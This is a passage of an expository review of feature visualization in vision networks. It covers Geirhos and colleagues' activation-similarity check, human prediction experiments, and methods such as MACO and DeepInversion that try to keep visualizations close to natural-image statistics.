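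The visualization is more similar to cat A than the airplane is, but its similarity is only slightly more than a third of the way from the lower baseline to the upper one. With cat B as the reference, it would score 0.67, because its correlation with cat B is 0.7 and the airplane's is 0.3. A single photograph can give a misleading score, which is why the score is averaged over many pairs.

Since the measure ignores magnitude, the image in the last row would even have a normalized similarity of 1.125. The concern is realistic because Geirhos and colleagues observed that visualizations usually produce substantially larger activations than photographs. But ignoring magnitude can only make the check more lenient on this point, so it can't explain why the visualizations failed.

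### The result and its controls

For roughly the first two thirds of Inception-V1, the similarity between activations for visualizations and for photographs of the same class stayed near the other-class baseline, then rose in the last third. In many early and middle layers, the activations for cat photographs were about as similar to those for pictures of flowers or pizzas as to those for cat visualizations.

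A score near 0 means that showing the same kind of object added almost no similarity, not that the correlation is zero. Geirhos and colleagues would have accepted such scores in the earliest layers, but the scores stayed near 0 in later layers, where they should have been higher. They concluded that "feature visualization does not explain how neural networks process natural images".

Pearson correlation led to the same result, as did cosine similarity. In the five-unit example, the cosines with cat A all look high, at 0.97 for cat B, 0.70 for the airplane and 0.80 for the visualization. But after normalization the visualization's score is again 0.375, so the choice of measure matters less than the raw numbers suggest. The scores match exactly because the example uses simple numbers. All three measures compare activations unit by unit and position by position, so their agreement isn't evidence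 that this was the right comparison.

A reviewer asked whether the visualizations failed simply because they are out-of-distribution. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has new pictures of the same classes as ImageNet, and standard classifiers lose roughly 10 to 15 percent in accuracy on them. NINCO has 5,878 photographs of things outside the ImageNet classes. The researchers recomputed both baselines within each collection but kept the old figure for the similarity between visualizations and ImageNet photographs. If unfamiliar images generally produced inconsistent activations, the same-class baseline should have dropped sharply, and the visualizations should have scored much better relative to it.

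Two NINCO photographs of the same thing were much more similar to each other than visualizations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that either being out-of-distribution plays no role in the visualizations' failure, or the visualizations are much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

The second reading seems quite plausible. NINCO shows unfamiliar objects, but its pictures are photographs with ordinary lighting, backgrounds and composition, which visualizations lack. The control also compares NINCO photographs with each other rather than with ImageNet photographs, so it shows that the network responds consistently to unfamiliar objects but doesn't test how it responds to a familiar object in an unfamiliar style. A better control might compare drawings of cats with photographs of cats. If the drawings also scored near 0, the check would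 be detecting a difference in style that doesn't stop people from learning something about cats.

Either way, an image that the network processes differently from any photograph is doubtful evidence of how it processes photographs. The two readings differ mainly in the remedy they suggest. If the cause is the image's distance from photographs, constraining the optimization to produce more photographic statistics should help.

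### Does low similarity mean a different path?

Geirhos and colleagues interpret low similarity as a sign that visualizations and photographs take different paths through the network. They define a path as the part of the network that leads from the input to the unit under study. If every unit is marked 1 when it belongs to a path and 0 when it doesn't, the Spearman correlation between the marks for two paths is 1 if they overlap perfectly and 0 if they overlap only as much as chance would predict. The actual check uses activations instead of these marks.

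But an active unit doesn't necessarily influence the cat unit. Suppose the first of the five units responds to carpet, and the cat unit's score depends only on the other four. On those four, cat A has the activations (3, 2, 1, 0) and the visualization has (40, 30, 20, 0). The order is the same, so the correlation is 1.0. Both images reach the cat unit by the same path in the sense that matters for an explanation, but the visualization scores only 0.375 on the check because of the carpet in the photograph.

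A more direct way to compare the paths would be to weight each activation by its relevance to the target unit, as Görgün and colleagues do. Another would be to switch off units one at a time and check whether the cat score falls for both the photograph and the visualization.

Another problem with comparing activations by position is that the measure can't distinguish the right feature in the wrong place from the wrong feature. Suppose there are two channels, one for ears and one for wheels, with four positions each, and a photograph activates only the ear channel, in the top left corner. Its correlation is −0.14 both with an image that has the same ear in the bottom right corner and with an image that has a wheel but no ear.

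Photographs of cats also differ in layout, which lowers the same-class baseline too. The normalization fully corrects for this only if visualizations are no more unusual in layout than photographs, and they probably are. Photographers tend to put the subject near the middle and the sky at the top, whereas standard visualizations often repeat a pattern all over the image, as Görgün and colleagues note. Layout should also matter less in later layers, because Inception-V1's maps shrink from 112 by 112 positions in the early layers to 7 by 7 near the end. This could account for part of the late rise. Averaging each channel's map before computing the correlations would show how much of the gap comes from layout, but Geirhos and colleagues do not report this comparison.

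Similarity would probably rise in the last layers even if the visualizations were poor, because activation maximization constrains the layers closest to the target unit most. The cat photographs in the comparison also have high cat scores, because the researchers removed misclassified ones. Both kinds of image therefore tend to activate the units that raise the cat score, even if their earlier activations differ. The school bus that a network mislabels as an ostrich would probably also become more similar to ostrich photographs in the later layers. Geirhos and colleagues likewise caution that the higher correlation in later layers does not mean the activations arise from the same paths.

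These objections weaken the claim about paths more than the measurement. Over most of the network, the visualizations were less similar to photographs of the same class than those photographs were to each other, on three measures. But the measurement covers only one network, one visualization method and the units of the last layer. It provides no direct evidence about hidden units, such as curve detectors, which much research with visualizations studies. An image optimized for a unit halfway through the network might match photographs well in the layers just before that unit, for the same reason that similarity rose near the end here. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that other networks might give different results.

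### Causes and correlates

Some defenders of visualization would see a difference from photographs as an advantage. According to *Feature Visualization*, optimization "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". The grass under a lawn mower is an example of such a correlate. In the five-unit example, the visualization largely leaves out the carpet, and this counts against it in the check.

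The article describes a unit for which optimization helped in this way. A plain visualization showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then optimized several images at once and rewarded differences between them. Some of these images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so fur texture was a better explanation than heads. Photographs that activate the unit supported this explanation, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

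This defence can explain part of the failure in Inception-V1. Photographs of one class are similar partly because they share typical surroundings, such as sky behind airplanes. A visualization without the surroundings can't reach the same-class baseline and arguably shouldn't. But photographs of cats also have ears and fur in common, so a visualization of a cat that left out only the background should still score clearly above 0. The defence explains the whole result only if nearly all the extra similarity between photographs of the same class comes from their surroundings, throughout two thirds of the network. That seems unlikely, although differences in layout could hide some of the similarity due to the animal itself.

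The defence also uses "cause" too broadly to explain the unit's response to photographs. Everything that optimization puts into an image may well be able to activate the unit, but only photographs can show how much each of those features contributes in practice. A feature may contribute very little, as the stripes do in the photograph of the tabby.

*Feature Visualization* describes this problem. Without constraints, according to the paper, optimization finds ways to activate neurons that "don't occur in real life". The paper places methods on a spectrum from weak to strong regularization. Weak regularization avoids misleading correlations but produces images with less connection to real use, and strong regularization does the opposite. The check by Geirhos and colleagues measures only the connection to real use, so it would give its best scores to ordinary photographs, with all their misleading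 correlations.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) addressed a separate question, whether people can extract causal knowledge from these images. They concluded that the images convey it less well than researchers had thought.

### Passing the check

Geirhos and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new visualization method run their check on it. Few have done so, though *Feature Accentuation* (2024) is an exception. Görgün and colleagues, for instance, evaluated VITAL mainly with other measures, including FID and a user study. There seems to be no published replication from 2025 or 2026, on Inception-V1 or any other network, although a similar test under another name would be easy to miss.

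The method in *Feature Accentuation* starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and exaggerates whatever in it activates the target unit. It maximizes

a(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where a(x) is the activation of the target unit, h(x) is the activation vector of a chosen hidden layer and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike ordinary activation maximization, the formula contains a term for the layers in between. The image may change only to the extent that its hidden activations stay close to those of the photograph. The procedure also applies the same random crops and other changes to both pictures at each step, so that the comparison between them remains fair.

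The paper measured similarity in Inception-V1 with the Pearson correlation. Conventional visualizations again had low scores in most layers, which supports the original result, though on the same network. The accentuated images scored higher on average than photographs did with each other. They needed the penalty, because with λ at zero they drifted towards something like an ordinary visualization even though they had started as photographs. With a very large λ, their similarity was very high in the early layers but declined in the later ones, so the best results came from a value in between.

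A high score means less here than for an image made from noise, because the starting photograph already has natural activations and the penalty favors keeping them. A photograph that the procedure left unchanged would also score about 1. The result does show that an image can strongly activate the target unit without having unnatural activations. To judge whether such an image explains anything, we would also need to know what changed and how much the unit's activation rose.

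An image can score above 1 by being average, without the individual details that make real photographs differ, so a score above 1 doesn't make it more natural than a photograph. For example, averaging the activations of cat A and cat B gives (3.5, 3.5, 2, 1, 0). This vector has a Pearson correlation of 0.97 with each cat, compared with 0.9 between the cats themselves, so its normalized similarity to cat A is 1.09. The accentuated images may have scored above 1 for a similar reason, since *Feature Accentuation* notes that a high similarity to the class did not require staying faithful to the starting photograph.

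An image with natural activations can also be misleading. When the procedure altered a photograph of an iguana to raise the activation of the "school bus" unit, it added bus-like features, although the original photograph strongly inhibited that unit. Someone who saw only the result might think the network had found something bus-like in the iguana. The paper recommends masking the parts of the image that were unimportant to the unit in the original photograph. It also cautions that realistic images are not automatically good explanations.

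Geirhos and colleagues give another example, in which every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and a unit responds to grass but not to cows. A visualization of this unit might show a realistic cow on grass. It would activate the hidden layers just as a photograph does and so pass the check, but most people would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. Real photographs of cows on grass would also pass and mislead people in the same way. The check doesn't establish which part of the image the unit responds to, which is another reason why passing it is necessary but not sufficient.

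For this reason, and because the visualizations failed the check, Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to generate hypotheses but not to confirm them. They also recommend combining visualizations with photographs from the dataset, but warn that an adversary can manipulate a network so that the photographs that activate it most are also misleading.

### What the extremes leave open

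A better visualization method might fix unnatural activations, but Geirhos and colleagues argue that it could not fix the limits of showing only the images that activate a unit most or least. They ask whether someone with this information can predict the unit's activation for other images.

The theorem assumes perfect visualizations. For a unit with activation f(x), a person receives the images with the lowest and highest activations, along with both values. A crude strategy is to predict the midpoint of those values for every other image, which is never off by more than half the range. The theorem states that no other way of using the visualizations can guarantee a smaller error if the person knows only that f is some neural network. For any f, there is another network with the same two extreme images and values for which the prediction is off by at least half the range.

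The proof needs only two functions. Let the whole image be a single number x between 0 and 1, and define

f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)

f₂(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − 2x)

Both functions have their lowest value, 0, at x = 0 and their highest value, 1, at x = 1. But f₁ stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises, while f₂ rises first and has already reached 1 at x = 0.5. At this midpoint, one unit is silent and the other is fully active. A person who knows only the extremes has to make the same prediction for both. Predicting 0 is wrong by 1 for f₂, predicting 1 is wrong by 1 for f₁, and predicting 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 for both. (The flat parts create ties, since f₁ is also 0 elsewhere and f₂ is also 1 elsewhere. Tilting them slightly would remove the ties and barely change the values at the midpoint.)

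If x is how much of a cat is visible, the first unit activates strongly only when most of the cat is visible, while half is enough for the second. A complete cat maximally activates both. The visualizations therefore don't even show whether the activation for a half-hidden cat is closer to the maximum or the minimum, and a second theorem proves this for neural networks in general.

Knowing more about the function helps surprisingly little. The same limit of half the range applies to functions that only ever rise or only ever fall, as f₁ and f₂ show. For convex functions, whose graphs never bend downwards, the guaranteed error is at least a quarter of the range. If f is a straight line in one dimension, the two extremes determine it completely, but this fails as soon as there are two pixels. A variation on one of the paper's proofs shows why. Take two units that compute weighted sums of a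 pixel x₁ and a pixel x₂:

p = 0.99x₁ + 0.01(1 − x₂)

q = 0.01x₁ + 0.99(1 − x₂)

Units p and q are both 1 when the first pixel is white and the second is black, and both 0 when the colours are reversed, so their visualizations are identical. For two white pixels, however, p is 0.99 and q is 0.01. This also shows a limit of the argument about causes. The visualization correctly suggests that both pixels affect both units, but it doesn't show which pixel has 99 times as much effect as the other.

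The theorem proves that every such unit has a misleading counterpart, but not that training tends to produce one. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which a network could easily learn, and they leave open how often trained networks learn them. They also built networks whose visualizations are unrelated to how the networks respond to photographs. In unmanipulated networks, people shown visualizations can predict somewhat better than chance which of two photographs activates a unit more strongly, so visualizations are evidently informative about at least some units. The theorem allows this, but it implies that such success depends on properties of trained networks that can't be seen from the visualizations alone.

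A collection of the most activating photographs has the same limitation, because two functions can agree at their five or ten highest peaks and still differ greatly near those peaks. Adding photographs with weak and moderate activations would help, since they show how the unit responds between the extremes.

If simpler functions are easier to predict from their extremes, then units that are closer to linear should have more useful visualizations. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of Inception-V1, using existing scores of how well people could interpret each unit. They started the optimization from strongly activating photographs and measured the angle by which the gradient's direction changed from one step to the next. Units with smaller angles in the first few steps were easier to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the score. The correlation was weaker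 over all 512 steps. They also measured straightness by the distance of the optimization path from a direct line, and this had no significant relationship with the scores. Geirhos and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary.

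## Activation strength and what people can predict from the images

The check in Inception-V1 used correlations, which ignore how strongly an image activates the network. It did not show whether visualizations would explain more if they activated the network no more strongly than photographs do. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on the same network in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They also tested whether people who have seen a unit's visualizations can predict how the unit responds to new photographs.

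### Ten times as strong as photographs

Borowski and colleagues visualized 45 channels from all nine Inception modules, the blocks of layers that make up most of the network. They used the method from *Feature Visualization* to make images that raise or lower a channel's average activation as far as possible. For comparison, they took the photographs with the highest and lowest activations among the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set. The synthetic images almost always produced activations about ten times as large as the photographs did.

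The researchers then stopped the optimization early, when the channel's activation roughly matched that of the photographs. That activation alone could not distinguish the resulting images from photographs, so their MAD would be about 0 and their AUC about 0.5. But the images looked no more natural than ordinary visualizations, had much lower colour contrast and hardly resembled meaningful features.

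This is less surprising because a single number constrains an image very little. In the invented example of the cat unit, an image of nothing but stripes could match the tabby's score exactly and have no ears or whiskers. Many pixel changes too faint to see can probably also add up to a photograph's level of activation before any recognizable shape forms.

Matching one unit's activation therefore doesn't make an image informative. The evidence about these images is informal, since Borowski and colleagues judged them by eye and did not report how well people could use them. Stopping early also leaves an image unfinished. A method that ran to the end while aiming for a natural activation might produce a better image, so the experiment isn't evidence against limiting activations in general.

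How strong should the activations be, then? Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat this as a trade-off. Let p(x) be how common an image x is among natural images, and s(x) the activation it produces. Of all collections of images with a given average activation, the one that departs least from natural images is

q(x) = p(x) · exp(βs(x)) / Z

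where Z makes the shares add up to one and β sets how much extra weight strongly activating images get. (The measure of departure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two distributions.) Suppose 90 percent of photographs give a unit an activation of 0, 9 percent an activation of 1 and 1 percent an activation of 2. With β = 2.3, the shares become 32, 32 and 36 percent, and the average activation rises from 0.11 to 1.04.

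In this example no value of β can push the average above 2, because the formula only changes how often existing kinds of image occur. Activations ten times those of the strongest photographs would require images that p doesn't contain. Even below that limit, raising the average activation moves the distribution further from the original. In a toy problem with points on a plane in place of images, Zhou and colleagues raised the average activation from 5 to 6 and then to 7. The distance from the original distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.31 and then to 0.51, even though the formula keeps the departure as small as possible.

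### Choosing between two photographs

The human test by Borowski and colleagues works as follows.

1. Show a participant nine reference images that activate a channel strongly and nine that activate it least. Either all of them are synthetic or all are photographs.
2. Between the two groups, show two new photographs, the queries. One comes from the photographs that activate the channel most and the other from those that activate it least.
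3. Ask which query also activates the channel strongly. The participant answers by clicking on a confidence rating from 1 to 3 next to one of the queries.
4. Reveal the correct answer and move on to another channel.

In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged the 45 channels with synthetic references, with natural references and with none. They chose correctly in 82 ± 4 percent of trials with synthetic references and 92 ± 2 percent with natural ones (margins are two standard errors). Natural references also made them more confident, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. Without references, they were close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

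Visualizations can help people even though they activate a channel ten times as strongly as any photograph, and the images that matched photographs in strength seemed to show nothing useful. Unnatural strength is therefore a poor measure of how much an image explains, though it is still a warning sign.

The second experiment used 80 channels and had 23 participants, 13 of them non-experts. With the same arrangement of references, accuracy was 72 percent for synthetic images and 91 percent for photographs. Experts did not do significantly better than non-experts. In the first experiment, it also made no significant difference whether the researchers had picked a channel at random or for its clear visualizations.

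These averages hide large differences between channels. For one channel, only four of the ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly with synthetic references, but nine did with photographs. For another channel it was the other way round.

Photographs may have an unfair advantage as references because the queries are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how units behave on natural inputs. That justifies using photographs as queries, but it doesn't explain why photographs helped more as references. If a unit responds to feathers, for example, the photographs that activate it most will probably show birds, and so will the query. A participant can then match birds with birds without learning that the unit responds to feathers rather than beaks.

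### Covering part of a photograph

The experiment in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* makes this kind of matching much less useful by using two copies of the same photograph, each with a different part covered.

1. Choose a photograph that strongly activates a channel of Inception-V1.
2. Try a square patch of 90 by 90 pixels at every possible position. The patch has the average colour of the pixels it hides.
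3. Keep two copies, one with the patch where it leaves the activation highest and one with the patch where it leaves the activation lowest.
4. Show a participant nine strongly activating reference images and the two copies, and ask which copy activates the channel more.

The visualization of the unit that responds to grass shows a cow on grass, so a participant may believe that the unit detects cows. They may still answer correctly in the first task, because the strong query is likely to show a cow on grass and the weak query is likely to show neither. But if one patch covers the cow and the other covers the grass, they will choose the wrong copy.

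The researchers recruited 50 online participants for each kind of reference image, and each participant completed 18 main trials. Two of the researchers also did the task to estimate the best performance people could reach. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. "Mixed" means five photographs and four synthetic images, and "blurred" means photographs that are sharp only in the patch that matters most to the channel.

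| Reference images | Online participants | Two of the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67 | 69 |
| Natural | 67 | 73 |
| Mixed | 67 | 68 |
| Blurred | 66 | 70 |
| None | 60 | 62 |

For the online participants, only the condition without reference images differed significantly from the others. Synthetic images showed no significant advantage, though they should have had one if optimization isolates the causes of a unit's response, as its defenders argue.

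The photographs lost their advantage too. Part of their lead in the first task may have come from surroundings and whole objects that the references shared with the queries. The occlusion task may also be too hard to reveal a difference. Even the researchers who designed it got no more than 73 percent right, and a patch of fixed size can't always cover a feature without covering its neighbours. Participants tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation.

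Geirhos and colleagues suggest that photographs are more helpful because the network processes visualizations along different paths. This could explain only the results of the first task, because photographs had no substantial advantage in the second. Their evidence about paths also comes from the last layer, while both human experiments used channels in hidden layers.

### Why ask people to predict

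Every statistic of hidden activations compares values inside a network with other values inside the same network, so a researcher who relies on these statistics has to assume that more natural activations make an image more useful. The human tests don't need this assumption because they measure whether someone who has seen the images can predict how the network responds to a new photograph. Realism improves an image's score only if it helps people make that prediction.

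Some older evidence suggests that measurements on networks alone can miss what helps people. In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019), Biessmann and Refiano used explanations of a classifier's decisions to select which pixels of a face to show. The explanation method clearly affected how well people recognized the emotional expression, but it had much less effect on a classifier's accuracy on the same masked pictures. The study tested explanations of final decisions rather than feature visualizations, so the result is only an analogy.

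People's ratings of how clear an image seems don't reliably show how well they can predict from it. Borowski and colleagues' participants varied widely in how intuitive they found the visualizations, and their average rating was near neutral, although people achieved 82 percent accuracy with the same kind of image. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), by contrast, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues asked people to describe features of six vision transformers and rate their confidence. People were most confident about features of DINOv2, a widely used model trained without labels, but they were worse at locating its features in new photographs than those of any other model.

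Human prediction is also an imperfect measure, partly because people can draw on what they already know. In the occlusion experiment, always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have been right 63 percent of the time, as would always choosing the copy whose patch hid the less varied region. Neither rule requires reference images. People who saw the visualizations were 7 points more accurate than people who saw no references, but only 4 points more accurate than these rules.

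People can also answer by elimination. If all the weakly activating references show corn and one query shows corn, the other query must be the right one. Colin and colleagues tested this by replacing the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry little or no information about the unit. Participants still chose correctly in 60.0 percent of trials for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer, both significantly above chance.

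Correcting for what people achieve by elimination can reverse a comparison. An earlier study gave the ResNet-50 a score of 83 percent and the transformer 80 percent, but the transformer comes out ahead after the correction. The weakly activating images may also partly explain the 82 percent accuracy with visualizations. However, elimination doesn't fully explain why people do better with photographs. When Borowski and colleagues showed a single strongly activating reference and no weak ones, accuracy was 73 percent with a photograph and about 64 percent with a synthetic image.

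### Less extreme queries

Both experiments used photographs from the extremes of a unit's activation range to find out how well people can do at best. But as the example of the half-hidden cat showed, someone can predict both extremes perfectly without knowing how the unit responds to images in between.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, first repeated the task of Borowski and colleagues on nine networks, testing at least 84 units per network with 30 participants per unit. Photographs were still better references than synthetic images on every network where they tried both. They did not use synthetic images for the two vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make them.

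Settings that suit one network can fail on another, so the researchers in this study adjusted the optimization for each unit. They looked for the most varied set of images that still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. Even though the synthetic images activated the units this strongly, they were less helpful than photographs.

The researchers then made the queries slightly less extreme for two of the networks, taking them from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top. Only about 12,000 of ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs activate the unit more strongly than these queries, so they were still unusual. Accuracy fell sharply with natural references and fell close to chance with synthetic ones. The researchers did not try synthetic references with even harder queries.

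The test might be unfair if a unit responded most strongly to cat faces and somewhat less strongly to car fronts, because references showing only cats wouldn't help with a query showing a car. The researchers looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found only one, which tapered off smoothly. That makes a sudden change in behaviour less likely but can't rule it out, since responses to cats and cars could overlap and still form a smooth curve. Either way, a visualization that fails at the 99th percentile is of little use for understanding how the unit responds to most photographs.

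### Automated tests and a missing comparison

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet with human participants would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposed simulating the participants instead. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel built a simulation that predicts human accuracy well.

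They use DreamSim, a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. For each query, they take its average similarity to the strongly activating references and subtract its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. If Δ₊ is the result for the strong query and Δ₋ the result for the weak one, the predicted probability of a correct choice is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(Δ₊ − Δ₋)))

where α sets how quickly a difference in similarity turns into near certainty. Suppose the strong query has similarities of 0.6 and 0.3 to the two groups, and the weak query has 0.4 and 0.5. Then Δ₊ is 0.3 and Δ₋ is −0.1, so the program favours the correct answer. The score for a unit is the average of P over 20 such trials.

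With photographs as references, this score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy across units. Even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82, because of chance variation among the 30 answers per unit. The researchers then used the score to pick the units that should be easiest and hardest in two networks, and results from 236 new participants matched the predictions.

DreamSim compares activations from networks other than the one under study. Its developers adjusted those networks to agree with human judgements of similarity, so the score measures how much the references visibly resemble the queries. Its success suggests that visible resemblance accounts for most of the differences in accuracy between units when the references are photographs. An image could have natural activations throughout the network and still fail this test because people can't see what it has in common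 with the queries.

More recent tests don't isolate the contribution of synthetic images either. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) computes how clear a unit's example images are and compares the results with user studies. Colin and colleagues asked 377 participants to click where a feature occurs in a new photograph or to describe the feature in words, so participants couldn't answer by elimination. But everyone saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and maps of the important regions together, so the results don't show how much the synthetic image contributed. Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL's images with 58 people.

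No published study seems to correlate the similarity of hidden activations with how accurately people predict from the same images, though there may be a recent one that has attracted little notice. Geirhos and colleagues come closest by comparing human scores with the angle by which the gradient turns during optimization, but that angle does not measure natural activations.

Much of the material for such a study is already public, because Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel released their participants' answers, the queries and the synthetic images for seven networks. One could feed those images through the networks, measure how closely their hidden activations match those of the photographs that activate each unit most strongly, and check whether people did better on units with closer matches. The comparison would have to control for visible resemblance, for example with DreamSim, because images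 that look more like photographs will probably also have more natural activations.

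## Visualizations built to match natural statistics: MACO, DeepInversion and VITAL

Borowski and colleagues held a single channel's activation to the level that photographs produce, but the images looked no more natural. MACO, DeepInversion and VITAL constrain much more than one number, and they differ in which quantities they keep at natural values.

| Method | Held to natural values | Where those values come from | Target unit in the loss |
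|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | strength of each wave in the picture | average over ImageNet photographs | yes |
| DeepInversion | mean and variance of each channel | values stored in the network during training | yes |
| VITAL | all the values in each channel, sorted | about 50 reference photographs or patches | only through relevance weights |

### MACO: a natural spectrum

Any picture is a sum of waves, from broad gradients to fine ripples. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). In photographs, the fine waves are weak. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that standard visualizations of a vision transformer put much more energy into the fine waves than photographs do. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG.

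Their method, MACO, sets every magnitude to its average over photographs and optimizes only the phases. If F is the transform that splits a picture into waves, and τ is a random change to the picture, then

x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)), with r = mean of |F(n)| over photographs n

φ* = the φ that maximizes the mean of a(τ(x)) over τ

The method only needs to crop the image randomly to about a quarter of it and add some noise. Because r is fixed, the method also needs no penalty to weigh against the activation.

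Fel and colleagues chose to fix the magnitudes because people recognize objects mainly by phase, so the constraint leaves free most of what makes a picture recognizable. For example, if brightness is measured from mid-grey, the four-pixel rows (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5) have identical magnitudes, although only the first is a single bright dot. MACO also uses the same magnitudes for a shark as for broccoli. The claim that its images "lie in the space of natural images", which *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats, is too strong, because MACO makes only one statistic of the picture natural and doesn't constrain the hidden layers.

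For the same reason, comparing hidden activations is a fair test of MACO. Fel and colleagues made 500 visualizations for each of three networks, with each visualization targeting one ImageNet class unit. They also defined three scores.

- Plausibility is the distance from a visualization to the nearest photographs of its class, measured on activations in the network's intermediate layers. Lower is better.
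- FID is the Fréchet distance between the visualizations and ImageNet validation photographs, measured on the last hidden layer of Inception-V3. Lower is better.
- Transferability is the percentage of visualizations that another classifier assigns to the intended class. The paper uses six other classifiers, and the table below gives their average.

| Score | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
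| Plausibility | MACO | 1,473 | 1,097 | 1,248 |
| | Standard recipe | 1,815 | 1,817 | 1,837 |
| FID | MACO | 230.7 | 241.7 | 312.7 |
| | Standard recipe | 250.3 | 257.8 | 318.2 |
| Transferability (%) | MACO | 81 | 64 | 91 |
| | Standard recipe | 40 | 40 | 38 |

MACO had the best result on every score, but transferability rose a great deal while FID fell by only 2 to 8 percent. Neither distance has a baseline for photographs, so we can't tell how much of the gap to natural images MACO closed. The FID is also not very reliable, because 500 images are few for 2,048 features. It presumably pools the classes, since there is only one visualization per class, although Fel and colleagues define it as a comparison within a category.

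They also removed MACO's components one after another on FlexiViT. With only the fixed magnitudes left, and no crops or noise, the FID was 324.5, compared with 312.5 for the standard recipe without its random changes. So the natural spectrum did not improve the FID by itself, and much of MACO's advantage depends on combining the spectrum with the crops. As components were removed, the class unit's activation rose from 5.1 to 11.7 while the images became less plausible. Zhou and colleagues' formula describes the same trade-off between activation and naturalness.

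The best evidence for MACO is an experiment in which Fel and colleagues gave 174 participants the task with two partly covered copies of a photograph, this time for class units in three networks. Participants who saw MACO images chose correctly more often than those who saw standard visualizations. The group that saw standard visualizations did not differ significantly from the group that saw none. MACO's advantage over no visualizations was 0.92 in log-odds, or 0.69 with a mask that hid unimportant parts of the image. An advantage of 0.92 would raise a person's accuracy from 60 percent to about 79 percent.

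However, the task was easier in one respect than the earlier version with hidden channels. One patch covered the part of the photograph that mattered most to the class unit, and the other covered a different object or a different part of the same one. A participant who recognized broccoli in the visualization could often pick the copy in which the broccoli was visible. The result shows that MACO makes classes easier to recognize, which is useful, but it is weaker evidence that people learned which features of broccoli the unit relies on.

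Fel and colleagues caution that a realistic visualization is not necessarily a good explanation. A visualization that reveals an unexpected feature may have to depart from the natural spectrum, which would worsen its score on their measures. MACO is still used, for instance in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*.

### DeepInversion: natural means and variances

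In *Dreaming to Distill*, Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) generated synthetic images mainly to replace unavailable training photographs, rather than to explain networks. They wanted to train a new network to imitate an old one without access to the photographs used to train the old one.

Many convolutional networks contain batch-normalization layers, which rescale each channel during training. To do this, the layers keep a running mean and variance of each channel's activations. The network therefore carries a summary of how its hidden layers responded to the training photographs. DeepInversion starts from noise and minimizes

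−log p(y|x) + α₁TV(x) + α₂‖x‖ + α₃ Σ_l (‖μ_l(x) − m_l‖ + ‖σ²_l(x) − v_l‖)

The first term is small when the network assigns the image a high probability of belonging to class y. TV(x) is the total difference between neighbouring pixels, and the α's are the penalty weights. In layer l, μ_l and σ²_l are the generated images' channel means and variances, while m_l and v_l are the stored ones.

Unlike MACO, DeepInversion constrains the hidden layers directly, but only one channel at a time. In the earlier example, two units always matched on photographs and always differed on generated images. DeepInversion's penalty would be exactly zero there, because each unit had the same mean and variance on both sets of images. Yin and colleagues also assume that activations follow a bell curve, but Görgün, Schiele and Fischer found that this does not hold consistently.

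The stored values also describe all 1,000 classes together, and the method compares them with the average over a batch of generated images. A zebra should activate a stripe channel far more than the average photograph does. In a large batch, images with fewer stripes can compensate, but a zebra optimized alone is pushed towards the average. Görgün and colleagues tested DeepInversion on a ResNet-50 and found a much worse FID with single images (123.77) than with batches of 64 (35.76).

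Yin and colleagues tested the images on networks that had no part in making them. The table shows how often each network classified images made with a ResNet-50 as the intended class. DeepDream, an older method, here uses the same class term with only the pixel penalties.

| Network | DeepInversion (%) | DeepDream (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (used to make the images) | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 28.0 |
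| Inception-V3 | 92.7 | 27.6 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 90.9 | 13.9 |
| VGG-11 | 80.1 | 6.7 |

The first row is the least informative because both methods optimized that network's output. The other rows show that matching the means and variances made the images depend much less on the quirks of one network.

DeepInversion images also worked as training data. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, a new VGG-11 network was trained to imitate an existing network. It classified real photographs with 36.6 percent accuracy after training on DeepDream images and 84.2 percent after training on DeepInversion images, compared with 92.3 percent for the network it imitated. On ImageNet, a new ResNet-50 trained on 140,000 DeepInversion images reached 73.8 percent, compared with 77.3 percent for the original.

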